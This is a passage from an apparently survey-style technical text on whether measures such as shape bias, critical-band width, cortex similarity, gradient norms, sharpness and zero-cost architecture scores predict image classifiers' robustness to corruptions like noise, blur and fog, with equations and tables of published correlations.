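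Counting the models as independent therefore overstates the precision. An $R^2$ of 0.95 corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.97. Fisher's formula gives this magnitude a 95% interval from 0.95 to 0.99 with 33 independent models, and from 0.78 to above 0.99 with six. With three, one for each architecture, the formula gives no interval. The effective number of independent models is unclear, but it is much closer to six than to 33.

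The curves still provide some information. Wortsman and colleagues found that a mixture in the middle is often more accurate on naturally shifted images than either endpoint, so robustness can rise and then fall between the endpoints. Tracking that bend is a harder test for a proxy than tracking a steady rise, and the amplitude measures did better than clean accuracy on these models. Estimating the fitted line from two architectures and using it to predict the third would show how much of this success carries over.

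The other 33 ImageNet models provide a partial check, because they were trained separately but many belong to the same families. Consistent distance on amplitude paths passes this check, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.82 on all three corruptions in the table, while the high-frequency fraction fails it. Consistent distance is therefore the more promising of the two for ranking models, but it is less suitable for estimating a model's accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, the fitted slope on the probit scale was about 0.07 among these 33 models and 0.02 among the CLIP models, so a line fitted to one group would give badly wrong predictions for the other.

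## Do shape bias and other likenesses to human vision predict it?

People can recognise objects through noise, blur and fog that cause many classifiers to fail. A network that processes images more like people do might share some of this tolerance, so researchers have used several similarities to human vision as proxies for robustness. The best known is shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape when its surface texture suggests something else. Texture consists largely of fine detail, which is carried by high spatial frequencies, so the case for shape bias overlaps with the argument that noise damages those frequencies first.

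### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured shape bias with images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles, from 16 everyday categories. A style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, combined them into 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is then

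$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these decisions, AlexNet in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. Shape bias alone may be a misleading proxy, because AlexNet has the strongest shape bias of the four networks but much higher error on ImageNet-C than ResNet-50.

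Geirhos and colleagues argued that a stronger shape bias makes a classifier more robust, since noise, rain and snow easily distort local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. To test this, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81%. It was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly all the distortions they tried, including uniform noise and low contrast, but less accurate on blurred images.

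The results on ImageNet-C depend on the score. The table's accuracies on corrupted images come from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which averages over 19 corruption types. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured the shape bias of the last two networks.

| Training images | Shape bias (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Robustness ratio | mCE (lower is better) |
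|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22 | 76.1 | 41.1 | 0.54 | 76.7 |
| Stylized only | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 0.66 | 77.3 |
| Both | 37 | 74.6 | 46.9 | 0.63 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 23 | 76.7 | 43.6 | 0.57 | 73.8 |

The four networks fall in the same order whether ranked by shape bias or by robustness ratio. However, the network with by far the strongest shape bias has the worst mCE. It made fewer errors than the ordinary network under all three kinds of noise but many more under defocus blur, zoom blur and changes in brightness.

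The network trained on both kinds of image improved on 13 of the 15 corruptions, and Geirhos and colleagues cite this result as evidence for their claim. But the network was also trained on more varied images than the ordinary network, which alone could explain the improvement. Later experiments that raised shape bias without improving robustness make this explanation more plausible.

### The critical band

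Another difference between people and networks is the range of spatial frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition, called the critical band. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured it in 14 people and 76 networks as follows:

1. Convert ImageNet photographs to grey and reduce their contrast to 20%.
2. Add noise confined to a range one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is double its lowest. There are seven such ranges and four strengths of noise.
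3. For each range, find the strength at which accuracy on a choice of 16 categories falls to 50%.
4. Convert these thresholds to a sensitivity from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the weakest noise is enough, and fit a bell-shaped curve across the seven ranges.

The curve is $f(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $x$ numbers the ranges from 0 for the coarsest to 6 for the finest. It gives the three parameters of the critical band:

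$$\text{bandwidth}=2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4},\qquad \text{centre frequency}=1.75\times 2^{\mu},\qquad \text{peak noise sensitivity}=2^{A-4}.$$

Bandwidth is measured in octaves and centre frequency in stripes per image. For example, a curve with $\mu=4$ and $\sigma=1$ is centred at 28 stripes per image and has a bandwidth of about 2.4 octaves.

The human band was 1.0 octave wide. The networks' bands ranged from 2.3 to 6.0 octaves, so noise at higher and lower frequencies that hardly affects people disrupted the networks. The three parameters together explained 51% of the variation in shape bias, and networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias.

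Subramanian and colleagues compared the band with adversarial robustness and did not test the ImageNet-C corruptions. Among ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, the band's parameters explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack. The more robust of these networks had wider bands, which made them less like people, yet Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the band may improve robustness.

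### Forty-eight networks that differ only in training

Both studies compared networks with different architectures. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper instead compared 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, all trained on ImageNet without outside data. Fifteen came from a series with adversarial training, one of them with an attack size of zero. Twelve used data augmentation, ten used improved training recipes, and six used contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image. The other five were an ordinary baseline, the three stylized networks in the table above and a network with fixed random filters.

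They measured shape bias with the cue-conflict images. For low-frequency bias, they removed all but the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of frequencies from the test images, divided the accuracy on each version by clean accuracy and averaged the four results. They calculated high-frequency bias the same way, but removed the lowest frequencies instead. Because these are separate tests, one network can score well on both.

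Gavrikov and Keuper changed the original procedure for measuring the critical band by using all 50,000 validation images and all 1,000 classes, and by dividing each accuracy by the network's accuracy on low-contrast images without noise. Dividing this way let them include adversarially trained networks, which do badly at low contrast.

They compared these biases with four outcomes, each an average over several tests except the last:

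- accuracy on images similar to the training data
- non-adversarial robustness, which combines ImageNet-C, the ten further corruptions of ImageNet-C̄, and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks find hard
- recognition of objects in drawings, paintings and stylized pictures
- accuracy under adversarial attack

For each pair of bias and outcome, they computed Spearman's correlation across all 48 networks, and separately across the adversarially trained ones and the rest. They used a two-sided permutation test with a threshold of 0.05. Six biases, four outcomes and three groups give 72 correlations, so three or four would pass this threshold by chance if none of the relationships were real.

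No bias predicted all four outcomes. Stronger shape bias was associated with lower accuracy on ordinary images. In the adversarially trained group, every outcome rose and then fell as shape bias increased, a pattern that a rank correlation cannot describe. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on drawings and other renditions, but not with the other outcomes.

The published figures suggest that robustness to corruptions falls at high shape bias because accuracy on clean images falls too. In the five networks trained against one type of attack, shape bias rose from 0.37 to 0.72 as the attack used in training grew stronger, while accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 40.1% to 28.8%. Clean accuracy fell in nearly the same proportion, so the robustness ratio, which divides ImageNet-C accuracy by clean accuracy, barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.53.

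Among adversarially trained networks, those that relied more on low frequencies had lower non-adversarial robustness. The trend was reversed among the other networks, although those with similar biases often differed widely in robustness. Across all 48 networks, the two trends cancelled out, and only robustness to adversarial attack still had a meaningful correlation with low-frequency bias.

High-frequency bias had moderate to strong positive correlations with every outcome except accuracy under attack, where the correlation was negative. The positive correlations were the most surprising result because, if noise destroys fine detail first, one would expect networks that can use it to be less robust.

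One reason may be that the test measures what a network can do with fine detail alone, not how much it depends on fine detail. The most accurate of the 48 networks on ImageNet-C, at 59.5%, was trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, and had the strongest low-frequency bias and the second-strongest high-frequency bias. The correlation also partly reflects a difference between groups, because the adversarially trained networks had almost no high-frequency bias and many had low accuracy on corrupted images. Gavrikov and Keuper note that robustness stops improving, or even falls, beyond a small amount of high-frequency bias. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only about 9% of images from high frequencies alone.

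A narrower critical band correlated with better accuracy on ordinary images and better non-adversarial robustness, while a wider band correlated with better accuracy under adversarial attack. Centre frequency did not correlate with any of these. Peak noise sensitivity cannot rank most of the networks because it was close to 1 for them, which means that even the weakest noise was usually enough to cross the threshold.

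Bandwidth was also a coarse measurement. At least ten networks had the same estimated bandwidth and centre frequency, yet their ImageNet-C accuracy ranged from 38% to 55%. Without the correction for low contrast, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an estimated bandwidth of 11,295 octaves, because noise in any frequency range pushed accuracy below the threshold and the fitted curve became almost flat. Estimates from the original 16 categories did not correlate with those from all 1,000 classes, so at least one version of the test measures the band poorly. A weak correlation between these estimates and robustness is therefore weak evidence about whether the band itself is related to robustness.

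### Why the earlier correlations vanished

Gavrikov and Keuper give three reasons why correlations in earlier work disappeared in theirs. First, earlier studies mixed architectures in one model set. Second, they often covered only one type of training or one outcome, and a trend among adversarially trained networks may weaken or reverse elsewhere. Third, testing was inconsistent because some researchers copied published scores obtained with different image resizing and cropping.

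Gavrikov and Keuper say that they can neither prove nor rule out a causal link with the networks they tested. They add that the clear trends among the adversarially trained networks may come from that group's uniformity, since those networks shared every training setting except the type and size of the attack. A bias that does not predict every outcome may also be useful in combination with something else. A repeat of the analysis on a set of transformers with one architecture gave results in line with those for ResNet-50, but all the networks were trained to recognise everyday objects, and results might differ for medical images, for example.

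The analysis does not control for clean accuracy in its correlations, and its robustness score includes ImageNet-A, which contains no added corruptions. Only networks with a strong texture bias did well on ImageNet-A, so including it could hide a positive relation between shape bias and accuracy on corrupted images.

### Does the cue-conflict test measure shape bias?

A correlation may also be weak because the cue-conflict test measures shape bias poorly. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the test's textures often contain pieces of shape and fill the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class an advantage. But human participants chose their answers by clicking on icons that show an object's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

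Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut images into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, but only 28% with a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up local shapes. People kept 76% with the six-by-six grid. This suggests that the ordinary network depends mainly on local shape, which a test offering only a choice between "shape" and "texture" can't show. However, such scores are close to direct measurements of robustness to corruptions, since smoothing an image is much like blurring it, and blur is one of the corruptions.

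Kim and colleagues criticise both the images and the score used to measure shape bias. When 22 people tried to name the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images, they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The score also doesn't reflect how well a network recognises either one. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

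Restricting predictions to 16 categories creates another distortion. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, the top prediction of convolutional networks matched the shape in only 4% of images, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three-quarters.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 source images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, and ten a distinctive texture, such as a strawberry. Shape images contain only white contours on black, and texture images contain only rearranged patches from inside the object. The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking of 1,000 classes:

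$$\text{shape sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is that position for shape image $i$. A correct first answer counts 1, a correct second answer 1/2, and a correct tenth answer 1/10. Texture sensitivity uses the same formula on the texture images, and shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

The two tests give very different results for adversarial training. One network with strong adversarial training had a shape bias of 0.74 on the cue-conflict images, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary ResNet-50. On the new images, its shape preference was 0.46, compared with 0.50 for the ResNet-50. The network had become worse at recognising both shapes and textures, which a ratio alone does not show.

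Kim and colleagues compared their scores with clean accuracy and did not test corruptions, but their 32 ResNet-50 networks are among the 48 that Gavrikov and Keuper tested on ImageNet-C. Matching the two sets of published figures gives the following Spearman correlations with average accuracy on corrupted images. The last column shows partial correlations.

| Proxy | All 32 | 12 adversarially trained | 20 others | 20 others, clean accuracy held fixed |
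|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.54 | – |
| Shape bias, cue-conflict | −0.55 | −0.95 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Shape preference, REFINED-BIAS | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Shape sensitivity, REFINED-BIAS | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Across all 32 networks, two measures of shape preference correlate with robustness in opposite directions, so a researcher could conclude that preferring shape helps or harms robustness depending only on which measure they used. Shape sensitivity seems to be the best of the three shape measures, but across the whole set it predicts robustness no better than clean accuracy does, and it adds little once clean accuracy is held fixed.

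The old cue-conflict score does better than expected in the last column. Its negative correlation over all 32 networks comes largely from adversarial training, which raised shape bias and lowered clean accuracy. Among the other 20 networks, those with more shape bias tended to be more accurate on corrupted images than others with similar clean accuracy. For example, a network with a clean accuracy of 75.3% and a shape bias of 0.16 scored 39.6% on ImageNet-C, while one with a clean accuracy of 76.7% and a shape bias of 0.36 scored 54.4%. The partial correlation is 0.83, and its 95% interval would be 0.60 to 0.93 if the networks were independent.

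This is a reason to test shape bias again with clean accuracy held fixed, but it is weak evidence that shape bias itself makes a network more robust. The networks compared were chosen after the results were known, and several share a training method. The most robust were also trained with augmentations such as DeepAugment and AugMix, which alter the texture or colour of training images and could raise shape bias and robustness separately.

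REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from each kind of training, such as a stronger shape preference after training on stylized images. Its white contours on black are also very unlike ordinary photographs, so a high score may partly reflect a general tolerance of unusual images.

### Following a network through training

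Comparing a network with itself at different points in training avoids differences in architecture and training data. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed one CLIP model from its random initial weights to epoch 65. At each point they measured its texture bias on the cue-conflict images and the share of its accuracy it lost when Gaussian noise was added to images from CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10.

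The model's reliance on texture and the share of its accuracy lost to noise both peaked early and then declined, with a correlation of 0.62. Clean accuracy was rising at the same time, but it does not explain the whole relation. The partial correlation controlling for clean accuracy, calculated from the published correlations, is 0.48.

Agreement with people about image quality is another likeness to human vision, and it can go with less robustness. The researchers compared the model's features for original and distorted pictures and checked whether the similarities agreed with people's ratings of the distorted ones. Agreement was highest early in training, when the model was most sensitive to noise, and the correlation between agreement and sensitivity was 0.84.

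All of these correlations come from one training run, so the stages, like the mixtures of CLIP weights, are not independent of one another. The earliest stages are also a problem because a model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. The study covers only Gaussian noise, the corruption most likely to show a link with texture.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, started training with blurred images of low contrast and weak colour and gradually made them clearer, following the development of human sight from birth to age 25. In one version, this raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 0.34 to 0.90, and they also report greater resilience to corruptions. Changing contrast alone raised shape bias to 0.73, while changing blur alone raised it only to 0.41. Because degraded training images can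 improve robustness directly, the experiment does not show that shape bias caused the gain in robustness.

### Similarity to monkey visual cortex

Recordings from the brain allow a more direct comparison with biological vision. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) used the responses of 166 neurons from two macaques' primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They showed a network the pictures the macaques had seen and fitted a linear formula to predict each neuron's response from activity in one of the network's layers. They measured how well the network matches the cortex by the correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for the unreliability of the recordings.

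The study compared 40 networks, 26 with ordinary training and 14 trained to resist adversarial attacks. Accuracy under attack had a correlation of 0.77 with the match to the cortex, and of 0.54 with how closely a network's mix of preferred spatial frequencies resembled the monkeys'. If the 40 networks were independent, the first correlation would have a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.87. But many share an architecture or a training method, and part of the relation comes from the difference between the ordinarily trained networks and those trained to resist attacks.

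Kong and colleagues found that adversarial training improved the match to the cortex in both architectures they examined closely, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. This shows that training for robustness can increase similarity to the cortex, but a proxy needs the reverse inference, that a network which matches the cortex well will be robust. Kong and colleagues suggest that building networks more like the cortex would make them more robust, and they cite an experiment in which training a network to both classify images and predict macaque responses improved its robustness to common corruptions. The earlier experiments with recordings from mice and monkeys also support this inference, but they involved only a few networks.

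Even if similarity to the cortex reliably tracked adversarial robustness, that would not be enough to predict performance on ImageNet-C. Gavrikov and Keuper tested networks from the same published collection as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that matched the cortex better than its ordinary counterpart. The network trained with the same type and size of attack scored 34.6% on ImageNet-C, compared with 41.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Choosing between those two by their similarity to the cortex would select the one that is less accurate on corrupted images.

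## Do gradients, curvature and other internal measurements predict it?

Measuring how much a network's output changes when its input changes is more direct than comparing the network with people or monkeys. The network's gradients measure its sensitivity to very small changes, without any corrupted images. It is less clear how well this sensitivity predicts robustness to fog or heavy noise.

### The Jacobian norm

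Let $f(x)$ be the list of class scores that a network gives to an image $x$. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives $J_{cd}=\partial f_c/\partial x_d$, which record how fast the score of class $c$ changes with pixel value $d$. A small change $\varepsilon$ to the image moves the scores by about $J\varepsilon$. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is noise, independent from pixel to pixel, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The products of different pixels' noise then average to zero, which leaves

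$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)\|^2\approx\sum_{c,d}J_{cd}^2\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_d^2]=\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2.$$

The Jacobian norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared derivatives. If one network's Jacobian norm is half another's, small noise moves its scores about half as far.

Benchmark corruptions are not small, however. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, moves a 32-by-32 colour image by a straight-line distance of about 5.5. The derivatives at the clean image may poorly predict how the network behaves that far away.

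Most corruptions also differ from white noise in their direction. If a corruption changes the image by $\bar\varepsilon$ on average, with covariance $V$, the same approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2=\|J\bar\varepsilon\|^2+\mathrm{tr}(JVJ^\top).$$

The Jacobian norm weights every direction in pixel space equally, which suits it to measuring sensitivity to white noise. Fog changes an image mostly in low-frequency directions, so the output of a network with a small norm can still change a lot under fog.

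The norm also depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on the predictions. What matters is how far the scores move compared with the margin, the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. With $h(x)$ for this lead, the chance that small noise reverses it is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{h(x)}{\sigma\,\|\nabla h(x)\|}\right).$$

Under noise with $\sigma=1$, a network with a margin $h$ of 10 and a gradient of size 5 makes an error about 2% of the time. A network with a margin of 1 and a gradient of size 1 makes an error about 16% of the time, although its gradient is only a fifth as large. Dividing the gradient by the margin removes the dependence on scale, because multiplying all the scores by a constant changes $h$ and its gradient by the same factor.

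Computing the Jacobian from predicted probabilities instead of scores does not solve the problem. Suppose that in a two-class network the correct class's score leads by 2, and the gradient of that lead has size 1. The gradient of the correct class's probability then has size 0.105. Multiplying the scores by ten pushes that probability so close to 1 that its gradient almost vanishes, although the predicted classes stay the same.

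These limits may help to explain why the Jacobian norm rarely predicted robustness well among the pruned CIFAR-10 networks of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues.

### Lipschitz bounds and boundary thickness

The Jacobian norm describes an average reaction near one image. A Lipschitz constant limits the reaction everywhere. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of images. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes it as the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small changes in the input. Together with the margin it gives a guarantee: no change smaller than $h(x)/(\sqrt2L)$ can alter the prediction.

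The exact constant $L$ is hard to compute for a deep network. A common substitute is the product of each layer's largest amplification, an upper bound that can be far too high. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two inputs and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers together change nothing. $L$ is therefore 1, but the bound is $2\times2=4$.

Even the exact constant $L$ predicts average behaviour poorly. Under the noise in the earlier example, the bound means that the scores of a ten-class network could move by up to $5.5L$. The Jacobian approximation gives a typical movement of at most $0.1\times\sqrt{10}\,L$, or about $0.3L$, because random noise has only a small component in the worst direction. Two networks with the same $L$ can therefore react very differently to noise.

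Boundary thickness measures how gradually a network's prediction changes from one class to another. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, compute it in four steps:

1. Take a training image $x_r$ that the network assigns to class $i$.
2. Use an adversarial attack to push it towards another class $j$, chosen at random. Call the result $x_s$.
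3. Move along the straight line between the two images and record $g_{ij}$, the probability of class $i$ minus that of class $j$.
4. Measure the length of the part of the line where $g_{ij}$ lies between two limits, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Averaged over images, the thickness is

$$\Theta=\mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1\mathbf{1}\{\alpha<g_{ij}(x(t))<\beta\}\,dt\right],$$

where $x(t)=t\,x_r+(1-t)\,x_s$ and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 inside the limits and 0 outside. Yang and colleagues used 320 images with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.75$, so they measured the distance over which class $i$ goes from a lead of 75 percentage points to a tie.

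For a linear classifier with two classes and weights $w$, these limits give a thickness of $\ln 7/\|w\|$, or about $1.95/\|w\|$. Doubling the weights and the bias halves the thickness but leaves every predicted class and every image's distance to the decision boundary unchanged. Thickness therefore depends on scale, as the Jacobian norm does.

Yang and colleagues trained each of several architectures on CIFAR-10 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with weight decay, and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup gave the thickest decision boundaries, and training without weight decay gave the thinnest. For every ResNet, VGG and DenseNet they tested, the training methods that gave thicker boundaries also gave higher robustness on CIFAR-10-C.

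The agreement across architectures is unlikely to be an accident, but it rests on a ranking of only three training methods. Mixup also changes the training images, which could improve robustness by itself. Thickness fell sharply whenever Yang and colleagues reduced the learning rate, a step that normally raises accuracy, so a fair comparison needs networks at the same stage of training.

### Sharpness of the loss

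Sharpness describes how the loss on the training images changes when the weights change, whereas the measurements so far describe the effect of changing the image. The usual argument for sharpness is by analogy. If a shift in the data moves the loss surface slightly, a network in a wide, flat valley should still have a low loss. This argument is looser than the one for the Jacobian, because there is generally no single change of weights that has the same effect on every image as a corruption does.

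With $L(w)$ now standing for the training loss at weights $w$, average-case sharpness is

$$S_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\rho^2I)}\big[L(w+\delta)\big]-L(w).$$

Worst-case sharpness replaces the average with the largest loss that any $\delta$ up to size $\rho$ can cause.

Both versions can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, and its loss is $(uv-1)^2$. The weights $u=v=1$ and the weights $u=10$, $v=0.1$ give the same function and zero loss, but the average-case sharpness, about $\rho^2(u^2+v^2)$, is $2\rho^2$ for the first pair and about $100\rho^2$ for the second. In many real networks, one layer's weights can likewise be scaled up and another's scaled down without changing the function.

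Adaptive sharpness removes this difference by changing each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, it is about $2\rho^2u^2v^2$, the same for both pairs. Adaptive sharpness still depends on the overall scale of the scores, so *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* also tests a version that first divides each image's scores by their standard deviation.

Even these corrected measures worked badly for large models. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative, both on ordinary ImageNet images and on three shifted test sets. Where it was negative, flatter networks tended to make more errors. The study found a similar reversal on shifted images among 72 CLIP models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet. Learning rate may explain this, because a low rate led to sharper solutions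 but also preserved more of the features that CLIP had learned from its much larger training set.

The same paper tested corruptions directly, with 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 transformers trained on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness correlated strongly with error on clean test images. But across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another. The trend was even less clear on corrupted images.

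Nakai and colleagues found that choosing by sharpness did slightly better on CIFAR-10-C than choosing by clean accuracy, but this result also came from small networks in a controlled grid. Sharpness may help to choose among networks that differ in one or two training settings, but it is a poor basis for comparing a ResNet with a transformer, because each architecture has its own loss surface and the argument about valleys applies only within a single surface.

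### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much a change in the weights alters the network's predicted probabilities, instead of its loss. For weights $\theta$ it is the matrix

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\right].$$

A small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the network's predictions by about $\frac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. This change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Computing $F$ requires no labels because the classes come from the network's own predictions.

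The main evidence comes from Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 networks with random combinations of batch size, learning rate and other settings, then tested them on a kind of image absent from the training data. One dataset contains handwritten digits at different rotations, so a network might be trained on rotations of 30 to 75 degrees and tested on upright digits. The other two, VLCS and PACS, combine images from several sources or styles.

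Vedantam and colleagues found that accuracy on the training domains was a good guide to accuracy on a new domain, but networks with the same training accuracy often differed considerably on the new domain. Measures related to Fisher information predicted accuracy on the new domain well. So did predictive entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes, and a measure of the distance between the features of training and test images. Vedantam and colleagues also list the Jacobian norm among the stronger predictors. According to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, the definition of sharpness they tried did not correlate well with accuracy on the new domain.

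None of these shifts was noise, blur or fog. The researchers also set aside half of the new domain's images to compute the measures, so the results are weaker evidence about conditions for which no images exist yet.

### Every network in a search space

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201 and so avoided the problem of choosing which models to test. This set comes from neural architecture search, the automated search for good network designs. Each network repeats a small cell with six connections, and each connection has five options: a small convolution, a large convolution, average pooling, a direct link, or nothing. That makes $5^6=15{,}625$ possible cells, of which 6,466 are distinct.

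All the networks were trained the same way, for 200 passes through the data with random flips and crops as the only augmentation. Jung and colleagues measured their accuracy on each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, and did the same for CIFAR-100.

The networks' ranking under one corruption was mostly unrelated to their ranking under another, which limits how well any single measure can predict robustness to all of them. If two outcomes are uncorrelated, a proxy that predicts both equally well can have a correlation of at most $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, with each. With four such outcomes, the limit is 0.5.

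Jung and colleagues computed the Jacobian norm and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for every network, before and after training. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Both measurements correlated well with accuracy under weak adversarial attacks but not under stronger ones, which fits the argument that derivatives describe only small changes.

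A proxy could have improved average accuracy on corrupted images only a little. The best of the 6,466 networks scored 58.6% on CIFAR-10-C, and a simple search that used only clean accuracy and tested at most 300 networks found one that scored 56.9% on average. The same search scored 56.6% when it used accuracy under a weak attack instead. Three other search methods also did slightly worse on corrupted images when they used accuracy under attack rather than clean accuracy.

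Adversarial training can strengthen the link between adversarial and corruption robustness. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) adversarially trained the same number of architectures. Their accuracy under attack had a relatively high rank correlation with their accuracy on every type of corruption at severity 5 except low contrast. The paper concludes that searching for adversarial robustness can guarantee robustness to distribution shift. A correlation cannot guarantee this, especially since low contrast is an exception and clean accuracy may explain the other correlations.

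### Scores from untrained networks

A zero-cost proxy scores an architecture with little or no training. It usually takes one pass of a small batch of images through a network with random weights, which often lasts about five seconds, according to *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022). Such scores can reflect only the architecture, because the network has not been trained.

Ha, Kim and Hwang (2023), in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*, introduced one called CRoZe for robustness. It compares a random network on clean images with a slightly altered copy on adversarially changed images. For each layer $m$, it computes the similarity of the two networks' features ($Z_m$), of their weights after one training step ($P_m$) and of their gradients ($G_m$), and then adds up the products:

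$$\text{CRoZe}=\sum_{m}Z_m\,P_m\,G_m.$$

The table gives Spearman correlations with the accuracy of the trained NAS-Bench-201 networks on CIFAR-10. SynFlow uses only the network's weights. GradNorm adds up the sizes of the gradients with respect to the weights. GraSP estimates how removing weights would affect training. NASWOT measures how differently the network's units respond to different images.

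| Score | Clean | Weather | Noise | Blur | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| SynFlow | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| GradNorm | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| GraSP | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| NASWOT | 0.69 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| CRoZe | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

CRoZe has the highest correlation in four of the five columns, but its lead over the number of parameters is small. Part of that lead may come from counting layers, because each extra layer adds a term to the sum and no term is negative. All the scores predict accuracy under noise and blur poorly. They do better for weather corruptions, but this may be because they predict clean accuracy, which is a good predictor of accuracy under those corruptions on CIFAR-10. Ha and colleagues did not hold clean accuracy fixed to check this.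 On CIFAR-100, the correlations for blur were much higher, at 0.50 for CRoZe and 0.49 for the number of parameters.

In a separate search space, selecting architectures for a smooth, gently curved loss brought no advantage on corrupted images. Networks found this way by AdvRush averaged 71.4% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training, while networks from PC-DARTS, which searches for clean accuracy, averaged 73.6%.

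Combining scores helps to predict adversarial robustness. In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to 15 scores for 80% of the 6,466 networks and tested it on the rest. For clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the most important score alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.84, and all 15 gave 0.97. For accuracy under four kinds of attack, one score gave an $R^2$ between −0.31 and 0.41 (a negative value is worse than predicting the average for every network), and all 15 gave between 0.65 and 0.88.

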